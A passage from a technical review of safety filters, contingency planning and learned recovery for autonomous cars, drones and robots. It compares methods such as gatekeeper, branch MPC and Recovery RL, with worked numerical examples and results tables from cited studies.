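where the weight α is large. This function is zero where a plan needs no violation and positive elsewhere. The limits again become slightly stricter with each step ahead, this time to force progress. In a simulated car, the limit was 2 m from the centre line and tightened by 4 mm per step. Suppose the plan puts the car 2.10 m from the centre line in ten steps' time. The limit for that step is 1.96 m, so the violation is 0.14 m. One step later, the same position is nine steps ahead, where the limit is 1.964 m, so the violation has fallen to 0.136 m. Simply keeping to the plan therefore reduces the total. A control barrier function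 on the last state of the plan makes the final term shrink as well.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that h_PB is itself a control barrier function, so they call the method a predictive control barrier function. From any state in a certain region around the envelope, the machine converges back to the envelope if no further disturbance occurs. In the simulation, the car returned from every starting point they tried at the edge of that region. The proof does not limit how long the return takes, and the machine breaks its limits until it is back. This can be acceptable for a lane edge or a temperature limit, but breaking a limit set by a pedestrian's position means a collision.

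The method also requires two optimisations in every cycle. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, trained a neural network to estimate h_PB directly. Their simulated race car had to cross an area with nine obstacles that its main controller did not account for. The network took 0.26 ms on average to approve a safe command, and the filter took 37 ms to replace an unsafe one, compared with 500 ms for the original method. At 3 m/s, the car travels 1.5 m in 500 ms and 11 cm in 37 ms. However, the simulated controller ran every 20 ms, so even the 37 ms correction would be too late on that computer.

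Errors in the network can cause needless corrections. In another simulation, with a pendulum, Didier and Zeilinger deliberately used networks too small to fit the data. Inside the envelope, one such network made the filter's corrections 9.3 times as large in total as those of the exact method, because h_PB is zero everywhere inside the envelope and a slight overestimate makes a safe state look unsafe. Redefining the function to be negative inside reduced the factor to 3.5, and also allowing a slower return to the envelope reduced it to 1.35. For the race car, they needed about 12 million training points, which took 20 hours to compute on 48 processor cores. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the network would not account for one that suddenly appeared.

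### Filters for learned models

All these filters need a model of the machine, which engineers often have to learn from data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) trained several neural networks to model the same machine. Each predicts the most likely next state and a region of uncertainty around it. The filter accepts a plan only if the regions from every network stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. If it finds no such plan, it reuses the previous one.

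The initial training data came from a safe but poorly performing controller. The filter led to significantly fewer violations than other methods for safe reinforcement learning, and to none when the researchers added a rough physical model. The method assumes that the networks' forecasts together cover the real machine's behaviour, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) deals more explicitly with the model's uncertainty. It restricts plans to a "certain set" of states and actions where that uncertainty is low. Within this set, the filter computes regions large enough to contain every state the machine could reach. The method assumes that the model's forecasts in this set are unbiased and its uncertainty estimates consistent, and that the model improves steadily as more data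 arrive.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) also train the filter itself to avoid both failures and states in which the model is very uncertain. As the machine collects data, the model can predict more states well and the filter intervenes less. On two simulated tasks, a cart that balances a pole and a two-legged walker, their method had about one hundredth as many failures as established methods.

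*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that uses no explicit model of the system. The filter is a quadratic program whose parameters are learned through reinforcement learning, and this structure still allows a formal safety check. The filter intervened less than the methods it was compared with and needed much less computation per step than model-based predictive filters. The safety check does not yet cover uncertainty about the system.

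Avoiding unfamiliar states is sensible while the controller has a choice, but an emergency may put the machine in one without warning. No plan that starts in an unfamiliar state satisfies the rule, so the filter has to follow an old plan or relax the rule. Several networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong forecast, so the filter may still treat its model as reliable after the model has become wrong.

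### Backup CBF, shielding and gatekeeper

Some filters keep a fixed fallback, as Simplex does, and use it to decide which commands are safe. This limits them to the recoverable set of that fallback, but they only have to simulate the fallback instead of searching through all possible plans. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods.

Backup CBF extends the car's h, the spare room that the fallback would leave, to machines that have no simple formula for it. It simulates the fallback from the current state and measures the margin to the limits along the whole path. A quadratic program then finds the command closest to the proposed one that does not use up this margin too fast. The machine carries out this corrected command, and the fallback is used only in the calculation. Wabersich and colleagues describe a filter of this kind that kept a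 racing drone inside a permitted area while a human pilot flew it at 100 km/h.

Model predictive shielding switches controllers instead of adjusting the command. Much like Black-Box Simplex, it simulates one decision period under the learned controller, followed by the fallback. If this path leaves the limits or does not end in Ω, the fallback takes over.

A third method, gatekeeper, applies the same test to many switching times. It looks for the largest T, up to a chosen horizon, for which the learned controller can drive for T seconds and the fallback can then bring the machine safely into Ω. If T is greater than zero, the learned controller's command passes unchanged.

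Suppose the obstacle is 45 m ahead and the learned controller would hold its speed of 15 m/s. The fallback needs 26.25 m, so gatekeeper finds

> T = (45 − 26.25)/15 = 1.25 s.

The car can drive on unchanged for at most 1.25 s before the fallback has to start. If gatekeeper tests only multiples of 0.1 s, it finds 1.2 s. It can store this result and count down, so it does not need to repeat the full search every cycle. Shielding tests only the first 0.1 s and repeats the test every cycle.

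Kim and colleagues prove that shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. Both use the same test, but shielding tests only one switching time, the end of the next decision period. If the path with that switching time passes, gatekeeper will also find it, as long as its horizon covers at least one period. So gatekeeper leaves the command unchanged wherever shielding does, and sometimes where shielding would intervene. A similar result holds for Backup CBF, except possibly at the boundary of the region where Backup CBF leaves commands unchanged.

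With a stationary obstacle, shielding and gatekeeper make the same decisions if they test at the same intervals, because a braking fallback never becomes safer as the car gets closer to it. They differ when the fallback is blocked now but will be free later.

### Needless intervention

The main objection to these filters is that they check whether the fallback would be safe, even when the learned controller could carry on without danger. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup", and illustrate it with a simulated car in a clear motorway lane. The fallback would move the car to an empty lane further over, but another vehicle occupies the lane between. Driving straight on is safe, yet Backup CBF and shielding started the lane change because their tests depended on the fallback manoeuvre.

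In a second simulation, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The fallback drove the robot into a recess in the wall. Backup CBF and shielding sent it back there whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then drove to the goal. The table gives averages over five trials of each task.

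| Method | Commands unchanged, corridor | Reached the goal, corridor | Commands unchanged, motorway | Computing time, corridor / motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, tests in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 1.3 / 3.0 ms |

Defenders of filters can therefore reply that much of the needless intervention comes from testing only an immediate switch to the fallback. Testing later switches as well removes that part, and takes little extra time if the computer runs the tests in parallel. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some needless intervention remains. If the horizon is too short or the tested times are too far apart, gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding. A poor fallback or an inaccurate model also restricts all three methods.

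In an emergency, gatekeeper can be risky because it can approve a command when the fallback would not be safe at that moment, as long as it will be safe later. Until then, the machine is outside its fallback's recoverable set, and its safety depends on the forecast of what the learned controller and everyone else will do. On the motorway, the approved time averaged 6 s, in which a car at the test's target speed of 10 m/s travels 60 m. In the corridor, if the robot's motor failed halfway to the goal, the obstacle could reach the robot before the robot got to safety.

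The forecasts in these tests were also easy to make, because the main controllers followed simple rules or used MPC and the obstacles moved predictably. To predict what a camera-based network will do over the next six seconds, a filter would have to forecast the images the network will receive. For such a controller, shielding's short test is less permissive but depends much less on a forecast that may be wrong. A designer can also require gatekeeper to approve a command only when switching to the fallback immediately would also be safe. This brings back some needless interventions but ensures the machine always has an escape.

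## View three: the controller plans for the emergency before it happens

In the earlier example, a slippery patch left a car unable to stop for a lorry 40 m ahead. A monitor or filter that reacts at that point has no safe command left, however fast it is. The car needed to slow down before it reached the patch. Supporters of the third view therefore include possible emergencies in the controller's forecasts and accept only plans that leave an escape from each of them. The car then needs no late switch, because its next action is already suitable whether or not the emergency happens.

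Zheng and colleagues call this proactive safety, and call methods such as Simplex and most filters reactive. A reactive method responds to a mode that the system has observed or reliably inferred, while a proactive method plans for several modes at once because the system cannot yet tell which one will apply. The distinction depends on this uncertainty, not on how far ahead the method looks. If a planner knows for certain that a crossing will be clear for two seconds and then occupied, planning for this is still reactive, since there is only one future to plan for.

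### A pedestrian who may step out

Suppose a parked van hides a crossing until the car is 20 m away. The car is travelling at 15 m/s and has the same fallback as before, a 0.5 s delay followed by braking at 6 m/s². To stop for a pedestrian who appears when the view opens, it must already have slowed to 12.8 m/s, the limit found earlier for a 20 m gap, before its sensors can detect whether anyone is there. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s², it must start about 35 m from the crossing. If the crossing is empty, the car speeds up again and has lost less than 0.2 s. If it had not slowed beforehand, it would hit a pedestrian at 8.7 m/s, as calculated earlier.

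A safety filter can enforce the same speed if engineers make it treat the hidden pedestrian as real. But a filter that intervenes only at the edge of the envelope would do nothing until 26.25 m and then have to brake at about 5 m/s². The planner accounts for both futures from further away, so it can slow down gently. It can also plan to get a better view. If moving to the left of the lane reveals the crossing from 26.25 m, the car does not have to slow down.

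The car has to slow down more when the uncertainty lasts. A pedestrian who stands at the kerb in plain view might step out at any moment, so the permitted speed keeps falling, to 8.4 m/s at 10 m and 5.3 m/s at 5 m. A planner that never ruled this out would drive very slowly past every bus stop. Designers therefore have to decide how probable one outcome must be before the planner stops preparing for the other. Zheng and colleagues mention a probability of 0.95 as an illustration, but at that threshold up to one in twenty of the pedestrians whom the planner expects to wait could still step out.

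### The scenario tree

Contingency MPC and branch MPC both plan over a tree of possible futures. All branches begin with the same actions and divide only when new observations can show which future is the real one. In the notation used earlier for MPC, with b as the label of a branch, the controller solves

> minimise over all uᵢᵇ: the sum over b of wᵇ · [ℓ(x₀ᵇ, u₀ᵇ) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁ᵇ, uₙ₋₁ᵇ) + φ(xₙᵇ)]
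>
> subject to, for every branch b: x₀ᵇ = x̂; xᵢ₊₁ᵇ = f(xᵢᵇ, uᵢᵇ; σᵢᵇ), xᵢᵇ ∈ X(σᵢᵇ) and uᵢᵇ ∈ U
>
> and, for every pair of branches b and c: uᵢᵇ = uᵢᶜ for all i < s(b, c).

Each branch has its own sequence of modes σᵢᵇ, such as "crossing empty" or "pedestrian present", and a weight wᵇ, which is often its probability. The number s(b, c) is the first step at which the observations can distinguish branch b from branch c.

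The last line is the non-anticipativity condition. Without it, the optimiser would plan each future separately, holding 15 m/s in the branch with an empty crossing and braking early in the other. The car couldn't tell which plan to follow, because from 35 m away it can't yet see whether the crossing is empty. The condition forces both branches to share the same actions until the car can see the crossing. The car carries out only the first shared action, then builds a new tree from the latest observations.

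The weights affect comfort and travel time but not the safety limits, which apply in full to every branch. Even if the pedestrian's branch has a weight of 0.001, the car slows to 12.8 m/s. For the guarantee to hold beyond the horizon, each branch must also end in a controlled invariant set for its own mode, which serves the same purpose as Ω in ordinary MPC.

*Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) turns selected forecasts from a learned model into the plan's branches, each with its own predicted motion of the surrounding traffic. Keeping the forecasts separate avoids averaging them, which can place a cyclist between two possible paths. The plan still accounts only for the outcomes that the selected forecasts cover.

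### Worst-case, weighted and contingency plans

A worst-case controller looks for actions that keep the machine within its limits whatever happens. The simplest version plans one fixed sequence, so the car would have to plan to stop at the crossing even if nobody is there. More refined versions also use a tree, but include every combination of extreme disturbances. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) describes worst-case control as suitable for a nuclear reactor but often too cautious for a road, which has many large uncertainties.

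A probability-weighted controller minimises the expected penalty. Suppose its designer makes the penalty for a collision equal to that for 1,000 s of delay, and the chance of a hidden pedestrian is one in 10,000. The expected penalty for not slowing down is then equivalent to 0.1 s of delay. Slowing down would add 0.16 s, so the car stays at 15 m/s. A designer can avoid this by raising the collision penalty or limiting the probability of a collision, but both remedies need a believable probability. Alsterda and colleagues doubt that anyone can assign one to a child's behaviour.

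The table compares the plans, assuming ordinary braking and acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Plan | Speed 20 m from the crossing | Time lost if nobody is there | If a pedestrian is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hidden pedestrian | 15 m/s | None | Hits them at 8.7 m/s |
| Worst case, one fixed sequence | 8.9 m/s | 1.2 s | Stops |
| Probability-weighted, with the costs above | 15 m/s | None | Hits them at 8.7 m/s |
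| Contingency | 12.8 m/s | 0.2 s | Stops just in time |

Many planners mix these approaches. *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (2021) starts from the worst-case method's list of extreme cases and adds probabilities from a predictive model. Others minimise the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes, so a rare disaster counts for more than it would in an ordinary average.

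### A car on ice

Alsterda and colleagues tested contingency MPC on an automated Volkswagen GTI taking a left-hand bend on a snow-covered road that might also be icy. The controller planned two trajectories that shared their first steering command, one for snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25 and one for ice with a coefficient of 0.10. It applied no comfort or smoothness penalties along the ice trajectory, because in an emergency the car only had to stay stable and on the road. At 5 m/s, the speed of the snow test, these coefficients give a minimum turning radius of about 10 m on snow and about 25 m on ice, so the two plans followed different lines through the bend.

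On snow, ordinary MPC followed the centre of the lane. The contingency controller made the turn gentler by moving wide before the bend and steering in early, then returned to the centre. There was no ice, so the detour was unnecessary.

The researchers then repeated the turn on polished ice. Under ordinary MPC, the car followed the centre line onto the ice, lost control and slid through the road boundary until it reached snow again. Once it was on the ice, no manoeuvre could have kept it on the road. Under the contingency controller, the car had already taken the wider line and drifted only 20 cm over the edge.

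This is good evidence that preparing for an emergency can help where reacting to it cannot, but the car still broke a limit. The optimiser treated the limits as soft, and its simplified tyre model sometimes predicted more grip than the ice could provide. The controller could only steer, because a separate system set the speed in advance. Alsterda and colleagues note that slowing down may have been the simplest solution. Planning the second trajectory raised the mean computing time from 4.5 to 11 ms, and the maximum was 16 ms.

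The controller can also estimate grip while driving. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compared a controller of this kind with one that assumed asphalt throughout, using simulated lane changes. The one that assumed asphalt became unstable when the surface changed. The adaptive controller followed the path well, apart from brief errors while its friction estimate adjusted, though even a brief delay might have been too long on the icy bend.

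### Guardrail costs in a learned planner

Yann LeCun proposes a related idea for AI systems in general. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a planner that uses a learned world model to minimise a cost. Part of this cost covers harms such as damage to the machine, and is hard-wired so that training cannot change it. One example is a driver who slows down before a junction in case another car fails to stop. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun calls the fixed terms guardrail objectives, applies them to the whole forecast trajectory, and describes the method as identical to MPC.

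LeCun presented this same design as AMI Labs' approach in an April 2026 lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026). The Paris company launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. In September, one of its vice-presidents said that it was in a "research and building phase", as reported in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

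A guardrail cost differs from a proved constraint because a planner can trade a finite cost against its task. Suppose it minimises

> task cost + λ · (predicted violation in metres).

If cutting a corner reduces the task cost by 3 units and takes the car 0.2 m into a forbidden area, the planner cuts the corner when λ = 10, because the penalty is only 2 units. Setting λ to 100 prevents this. But if the world model overestimates the clearance by 0.2 m, the predicted violation is zero, and no value of λ helps. An optimiser that compares thousands of plans is likely to find the ones where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

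A guardrail can also be incomplete. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that planning can fail even with accurate forecasts if the designer leaves out a safety objective. And if the guardrail is calculated from the model's latent state, further training can change what that state represents while the guardrail's formula stays the same.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety penalty with a checked escape in simulated parking. Both planners used the world model LeWorldModel. One heavily penalised plans with a predicted collision. The other translated the latent forecasts into physical positions and, much like gatekeeper, kept only as much of each plan as the vehicle could follow and still stop safely. Each setting had 96 trials.

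| Setting | Unsafe trials, penalty | Unsafe trials, checked escape | Successful trials, penalty / checked escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36.5% | 0% | 29.2% / 84.4% |
| Lorry with trailer | 41.7% | 0% | 35.4% / 82.3% |
| Car, photorealistic images | 12.5% | 0% | 57.3% / 99.0% |

The two planners also differed in how they forecast motion, so the escape does not explain the whole gap. A fairer comparison is with the second planner with only its safety check removed, which was unsafe in 34.4% of the trials with the trailer. No failures in 288 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

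The planner with the escape also has a proof, based on measured forecast errors. Kim and colleagues took 1,000 recorded drives that they had not used for training, found the largest scaled error in each, and widened every forecast enough to cover 95% of those errors. The proof then gives at least a 95% probability that a plan keeps within its limits at each 0.2 s step. It assumes that the new drive resembles the recorded ones, that the planner starts with a valid escape, that the obstacles stay still, and that the map of them is conservative. In an emergency, the drive could easily differ from the recorded ones, or the obstacles could easily move. So a proved constraint can fail too, but we know the conditions under which it holds, whereas a finite penalty guarantees nothing even when the forecast is correct.

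### Too many branches

The most common objection is the size of the tree. Three road users with three possible behaviours each produce 27 combinations, or 729 if each can change behaviour once more within the horizon. The remedies in *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (2022) are to stop branching after a few steps and to let the branches divide less often than the controller updates the car's state. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) speeds up the calculation by solving parts of it in parallel. Zheng and colleagues cite planners for dense traffic with hidden road users that ran in tens of milliseconds on real vehicle platforms, but they add that faster solvers only allow larger trees and do not stop the growth in combinations.

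Planners therefore have to leave some branches out. Dropping the least probable ones would remove the emergencies first, so it is safer to group futures by the response they need. A child, a cyclist and a fallen box behind the van all require the car to stop before the same point, so one branch can cover all three. Similarly, Alsterda and colleagues needed only two branches because they planned for the most slippery surface they expected and not for every level of grip.

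The branching time, when the branches divide, is also a forecast and can be wrong. Suppose the planner expects to detect a pedestrian as soon as the view opens at 20 m, but perception takes 0.3 s longer. At 12.8 m/s the car travels another 3.8 m in that time and hits the pedestrian at about 6.8 m/s. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) adjusts the branching time while the car drives. Until the branches divide, the car follows a plan that meets the limits of every branch. A later branching time is safer but slows the car, as with the pedestrian at the kerb.

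### An emergency without a branch

A more serious objection is that the tree contains only emergencies that people listed or a learned forecaster predicted, and others happen on real roads. Supporters reply that each branch prepares a response that can work for more than one event. A car that can always stop within the distance it can see is ready for many obstacles that nobody listed. But a plan to stop doesn't help if the unlisted event disables the brakes, and it may do harm if stopping is itself dangerous.

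Internal faults are also hard to cover because a sensor or actuator can fail at any moment without warning, so a planner would need to keep an escape open from every such fault at all times. Zheng and colleagues find that engineers mostly respond to these faults after they occur, and use branching mainly for the behaviour of other road users.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a system in which a fast anomaly test triggers a slower language model that chooses a response to an unfamiliar event. Branch MPC keeps several fallbacks feasible while the language model runs. The system's developers tested it on simulated driving with perception failures and on landing quadrotors. If the language model took 2 s, a car at 15 m/s would travel 30 m before the model chose a response, so every fallback would have to remain feasible over that distance. The model can also choose only from the fallbacks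 that the designers provided.

A safety filter can check the finished plan as a last precaution, but if engineers built it from the same list of modes as the controller, it will miss the same emergencies.

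## View four: the controller learns to recover by itself

A car sliding sideways on ice is already outside the envelopes described so far. A fallback that only brakes does little to help, because the tyres have almost no grip left and hard braking uses up the grip needed for steering. A rally driver might steer into the slide and add some throttle, having practised this hundreds of times. Supporters of the fourth view want the learned controller to have the same practice. They regard a fixed fallback as crude, because its designers choose one manoeuvre before they know what the emergency will be. A policy trained on thousands of skids, falls and faults can choose a response that suits the current emergency, and it may save a machine that stopping would not, such as a drone, which falls if its motors stop.

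*Race to Recovery* (2026) makes this case for cars. Electronic stability control, standard in modern cars, mainly prevents loss of control and does little to help a car recover from it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy to race in simulation, and it learned to drift because drifting saved time. They then trained it further with a reward for regaining a stable state as quickly as possible. On a physical car at one-tenth scale, the policy did better than Stanley, a standard path-following controller, from every loss-of-control state they tested. From one hard state it recovered half the time, while Stanley never did. The gain came mainly from the racing practice, since starting the training runs from a wider range of states was not enough to produce it.

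### Practising emergencies in simulation

Practising skids in real cars can damage them, so most of the practice takes place in a simulator. With domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for grip, mass and actuator delay at the start of each run, so the policy cannot rely on particular values. With fault injection, the simulator also introduces a fault during the run, such as a weakened motor or a frozen sensor reading. In the simplest design, the policy is trained on the usual reward with a penalty for crashing. There is no trigger for switching to a fallback, because the same policy is in control before, during and after the emergency.

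The designer still has to choose the training range. A policy trained on friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.9 was not trained for polished ice at 0.1. A wider range can include the ice, but a policy that cannot identify the surface then has to drive on dry asphalt as if it might be icy.

Online adaptation reduces this problem by giving the policy a short history of its commands and their results. If the policy commanded 6 m/s² of braking and the car slowed at 3 m/s², the road probably has half the expected grip. The policy learns to make this inference in training because doing so increases its reward, so nobody has to program it. But it can't adapt until the history contains evidence of the change. If it needs 0.3 s of braking to recognise ice, a car at 15 m/s travels more than 4 m before the policy can adapt.

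### A separate policy for recovery

A single policy has to weigh progress against safety in every action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divided the work between a task policy, which learns only from the task reward, and a recovery policy, which learns only to reduce risk. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of taking action a in state s:

> Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · (the expected Q at the next step).

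Here c is 1 if the machine is breaking a limit now and 0 otherwise, and γ, which is at most 1, makes distant violations count for less. The recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action with

> Q(s, a) > ε.

The values of γ and ε determine how early this happens. Suppose γ = 0.9, ε = 0.3, and the controller makes ten decisions a second. A crash that is certain to happen in 1.1 s has a risk of 0.31 and triggers the recovery policy, but one that is certain to happen in 1.2 s has a risk of only 0.28 and does not. At 15 m/s, the car would be about 16 m from the obstacle when recovery starts, but it needs 26.25 m to stop. A larger γ or a smaller ε triggers recovery earlier but also causes more false alarms.

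The critic can learn about violations only from examples, so Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately collected some before training the task policy, for instance by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. The method did much worse without this preparation. In a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough.

The researchers measured successes per violation. On six simulated tasks, this ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as for the next best method. It was about three times as high on a physical surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so either danger was often easier to detect than to escape, or it was detected too late.

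### Safety filters in a latent space

Some failures are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define with a formula, such as spilling the contents of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise failures from a world model's latent state z. Its output ℓ(z) is negative in a failure. They then applied reachability analysis inside the world model's forecasts, where z′ is the latent state that follows action a:

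> V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the largest V(z′) over all actions a }.

As before, a negative V means that failure is unavoidable. A latent state with hundreds of dimensions has far too many to compute V on a grid, so a network learns V by reinforcement learning, along with a policy that keeps V as high as possible. This safety policy takes over when the V forecast for the next step falls close to zero.

In one simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the fall only at step 28, when they were down. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. The same approach was tested on a physical arm, with a badly trained policy that spilled sweets from an open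 bag. The policy often spilled about 85% of the bag without the filter, but with it, all but one of the runs with a spill lost less than 5%.

A world model that learns only to forecast may discard a detail that matters for safety, and the filter makes the same decision for any two scenes with the same latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. They placed a block in the maze that was visible in the camera image but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. They compared three ways of using the safety labels and set each filter's threshold so that it missed about 2% of dangerous actions.

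| Where the safety labels enter | Missed dangers caused by the block | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the finished world model | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder for safety | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first filter met its target of missing 2% of dangers on average because it worked well for walls, which never moved. It missed dangers from the newly placed block at more than seven times that rate. This is a serious weakness in an emergency, where the danger is often something new in the scene. The separate encoder reads the camera image directly, so it can keep information that the world model drops. With the filter based on this encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter, and the share of runs ending in a collision with a wall or the block fell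 from 48% to 7%.

Mootz and colleagues also measured how much the latent states mix safe and dangerous cases. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and measured the share of safe actions whose cell also contained a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to block every recorded dangerous one. The share was 96 to 97% for the ordinary world model and 44 to 46% for the separate encoder. These results come from one maze and one world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) demonstrates that this kind of filter can also fail when the world model predicts a safe outcome in a scene unlike its training data.

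### Where and when to intervene

Both kinds of learned recovery above take over after the controller has chosen its action. Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAYA*, argue that this is often too late, because the original plan may already have used up the thrust or grip that recovery needs. Their controller therefore uses a learned estimate of recoverability while it plans.

The training signal comes from simulated runs. For each moment t, the researchers recorded

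> y(t) = the smallest margin to failure between t and t + H,

where H is the time allowed for recovery. A network learned to predict y from signals available on board, such as tilt, turning rate and remaining motor power for a drone, or wheel slip and recent tracking errors for a car. The prediction then affects an ordinary MPC controller in two ways. It adds a constraint that penalises plans with too small a predicted margin. It also feeds a scheduler, which outputs a number w between 0 and 1. As w rises, the controller gives less weight to goals that can wait and more to those that recovery depends on. A drone in trouble may drift off its path, for instance, but has to control its tilt.

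The learned parts never choose the action and cannot loosen any existing limit. Mahajan and colleagues compared the full design with simpler versions in 4,200 simulated drone flights and 3,000 simulated drives on slippery patches.

| Controller | Drone survived | Car survived |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| Learned estimate corrects the finished action | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Learned estimate used inside the optimiser | 37.5% | 40.6% |
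| Learned estimate and changing weights (RAYA) | 40.8% | 48.7% |

For the drone, correcting the finished action hardly helped. In one flight, RAYA began to respond at 0.75 s. Correcting the finished action first became infeasible 0.1 s later, although the drone did not fail until 5.45 s. An estimate computed by reachability analysis also helped more inside the optimiser than after it, so the timing mattered even without a learned estimate. For the car, most of the gain came from changing the weights. Keeping them permanently at their emergency values gave a survival rate of 44.8%, so it also helped to change them only when necessary.

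The researchers then flew a physical 35 g drone in wind from two fans, with either a 3 g weight attached or the command to one motor cut by 40%. RAYA completed all ten flights, although the drone touched the floor in one. Three other controllers failed in every flight. When the learned estimate corrected only the finished action, more than 93% of the attempted corrections were infeasible. Ten successes in ten flights are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four, and more than half of RAYA's simulated runs failed. In the strongest winds, survival rates fell sharply with every controller because the necessary correction approached the motors' limit.

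### A ladder of fallbacks

A learned controller can help choose the best action without making the final decision on safety. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which forecasts latent states instead of images. At each step, the model predicts the progress of up to 16 candidate plans and their risks of collision, getting stuck and failure, then ranks the plans using these predictions. A shield with no learned parts then rejects every plan that breaks a limit or leaves the robot unable to stop safely. The robot carries out the highest-ranked plan that remains.

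If none remains, the robot works down a ladder until something succeeds:

1. It stops with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for that robot.
2. It retraces its recent movements to the last state in which it had an acceptable plan.
3. It searches again, with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. It asks a human to take over by remote control.

The order suits a slow robot in a building better than a car on a motorway, because the car cannot reverse to where it was five seconds ago. The ladder also depends on the stop being safe, because the later steps work only if the robot has time to wait.

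Zhong and colleagues state that every guarantee comes from the shield and the ladder, and none from the world model. Their tests support this caution, because the model missed 14% of collisions at its chosen threshold. In 600 simulated episodes per setup, the robot's original policy succeeded in 54% and had a collision in 18%. Adding only the shield cut collisions to 4% and left success almost unchanged at 55%. Adding the learned ranking as well raised success to 62%, with collisions in 3%, so it mainly helped the robot finish more tasks. Removing failed runs from the learned part's training data lowered success by 4 percentage points and raised collisions by 3.

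Dividing the work this way also makes slow forecasts tolerable. On the robot's own computer, a typical decision took 590 ms, but the shield took 14 ms and did not have to wait for the ranking. The shield protects only against hazards in its own model, so it could still miss a glass door or an unexpectedly heavy load. Waymo's robotaxis divide the work less sharply, since the learned component that generates their trajectories also supplies signals for validating them.

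### Does the policy come to depend on its filter?

A safety filter makes training safer, but it can also keep a policy from learning from its mistakes. If the filter brakes every time the policy tries to drive into a wall, the policy never experiences the crash and may never learn to brake. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) explains that once a filter completely replaces an action, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the result contains little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

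Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to test this. The agents learned to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. In the docking task, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached. The researchers tested each trained agent with the filter on and off. The table gives the docking results for one learning algorithm and one type of filter.

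| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. In two dimensions, many agents had apparently left the braking to it. Even in the same setup, some agents became dependent and others did not, though only the random seed differed. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. On the pendulum, none of the corresponding agents became dependent. Agents trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking limits, were consistently among the best when tested without one. This training has to be done in a simulator if mistakes would destroy the real machine.

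The result also depends on which action the policy learns from after an intervention. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action, since that produced the outcome. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead recorded the task policy's proposed action as if the machine had carried it out. Without this relabelling, their task policy rarely succeeded. Relabelling works because the task policy then treats the recovery policy as part of its environment, and learns what happens when it proposes something dangerous while the recovery policy is available. What it learns is useful as long as the recovery policy stays available. The retraining in the Neural Simplex Architecture avoids this dependence by simulating the rejected command and penalising it.

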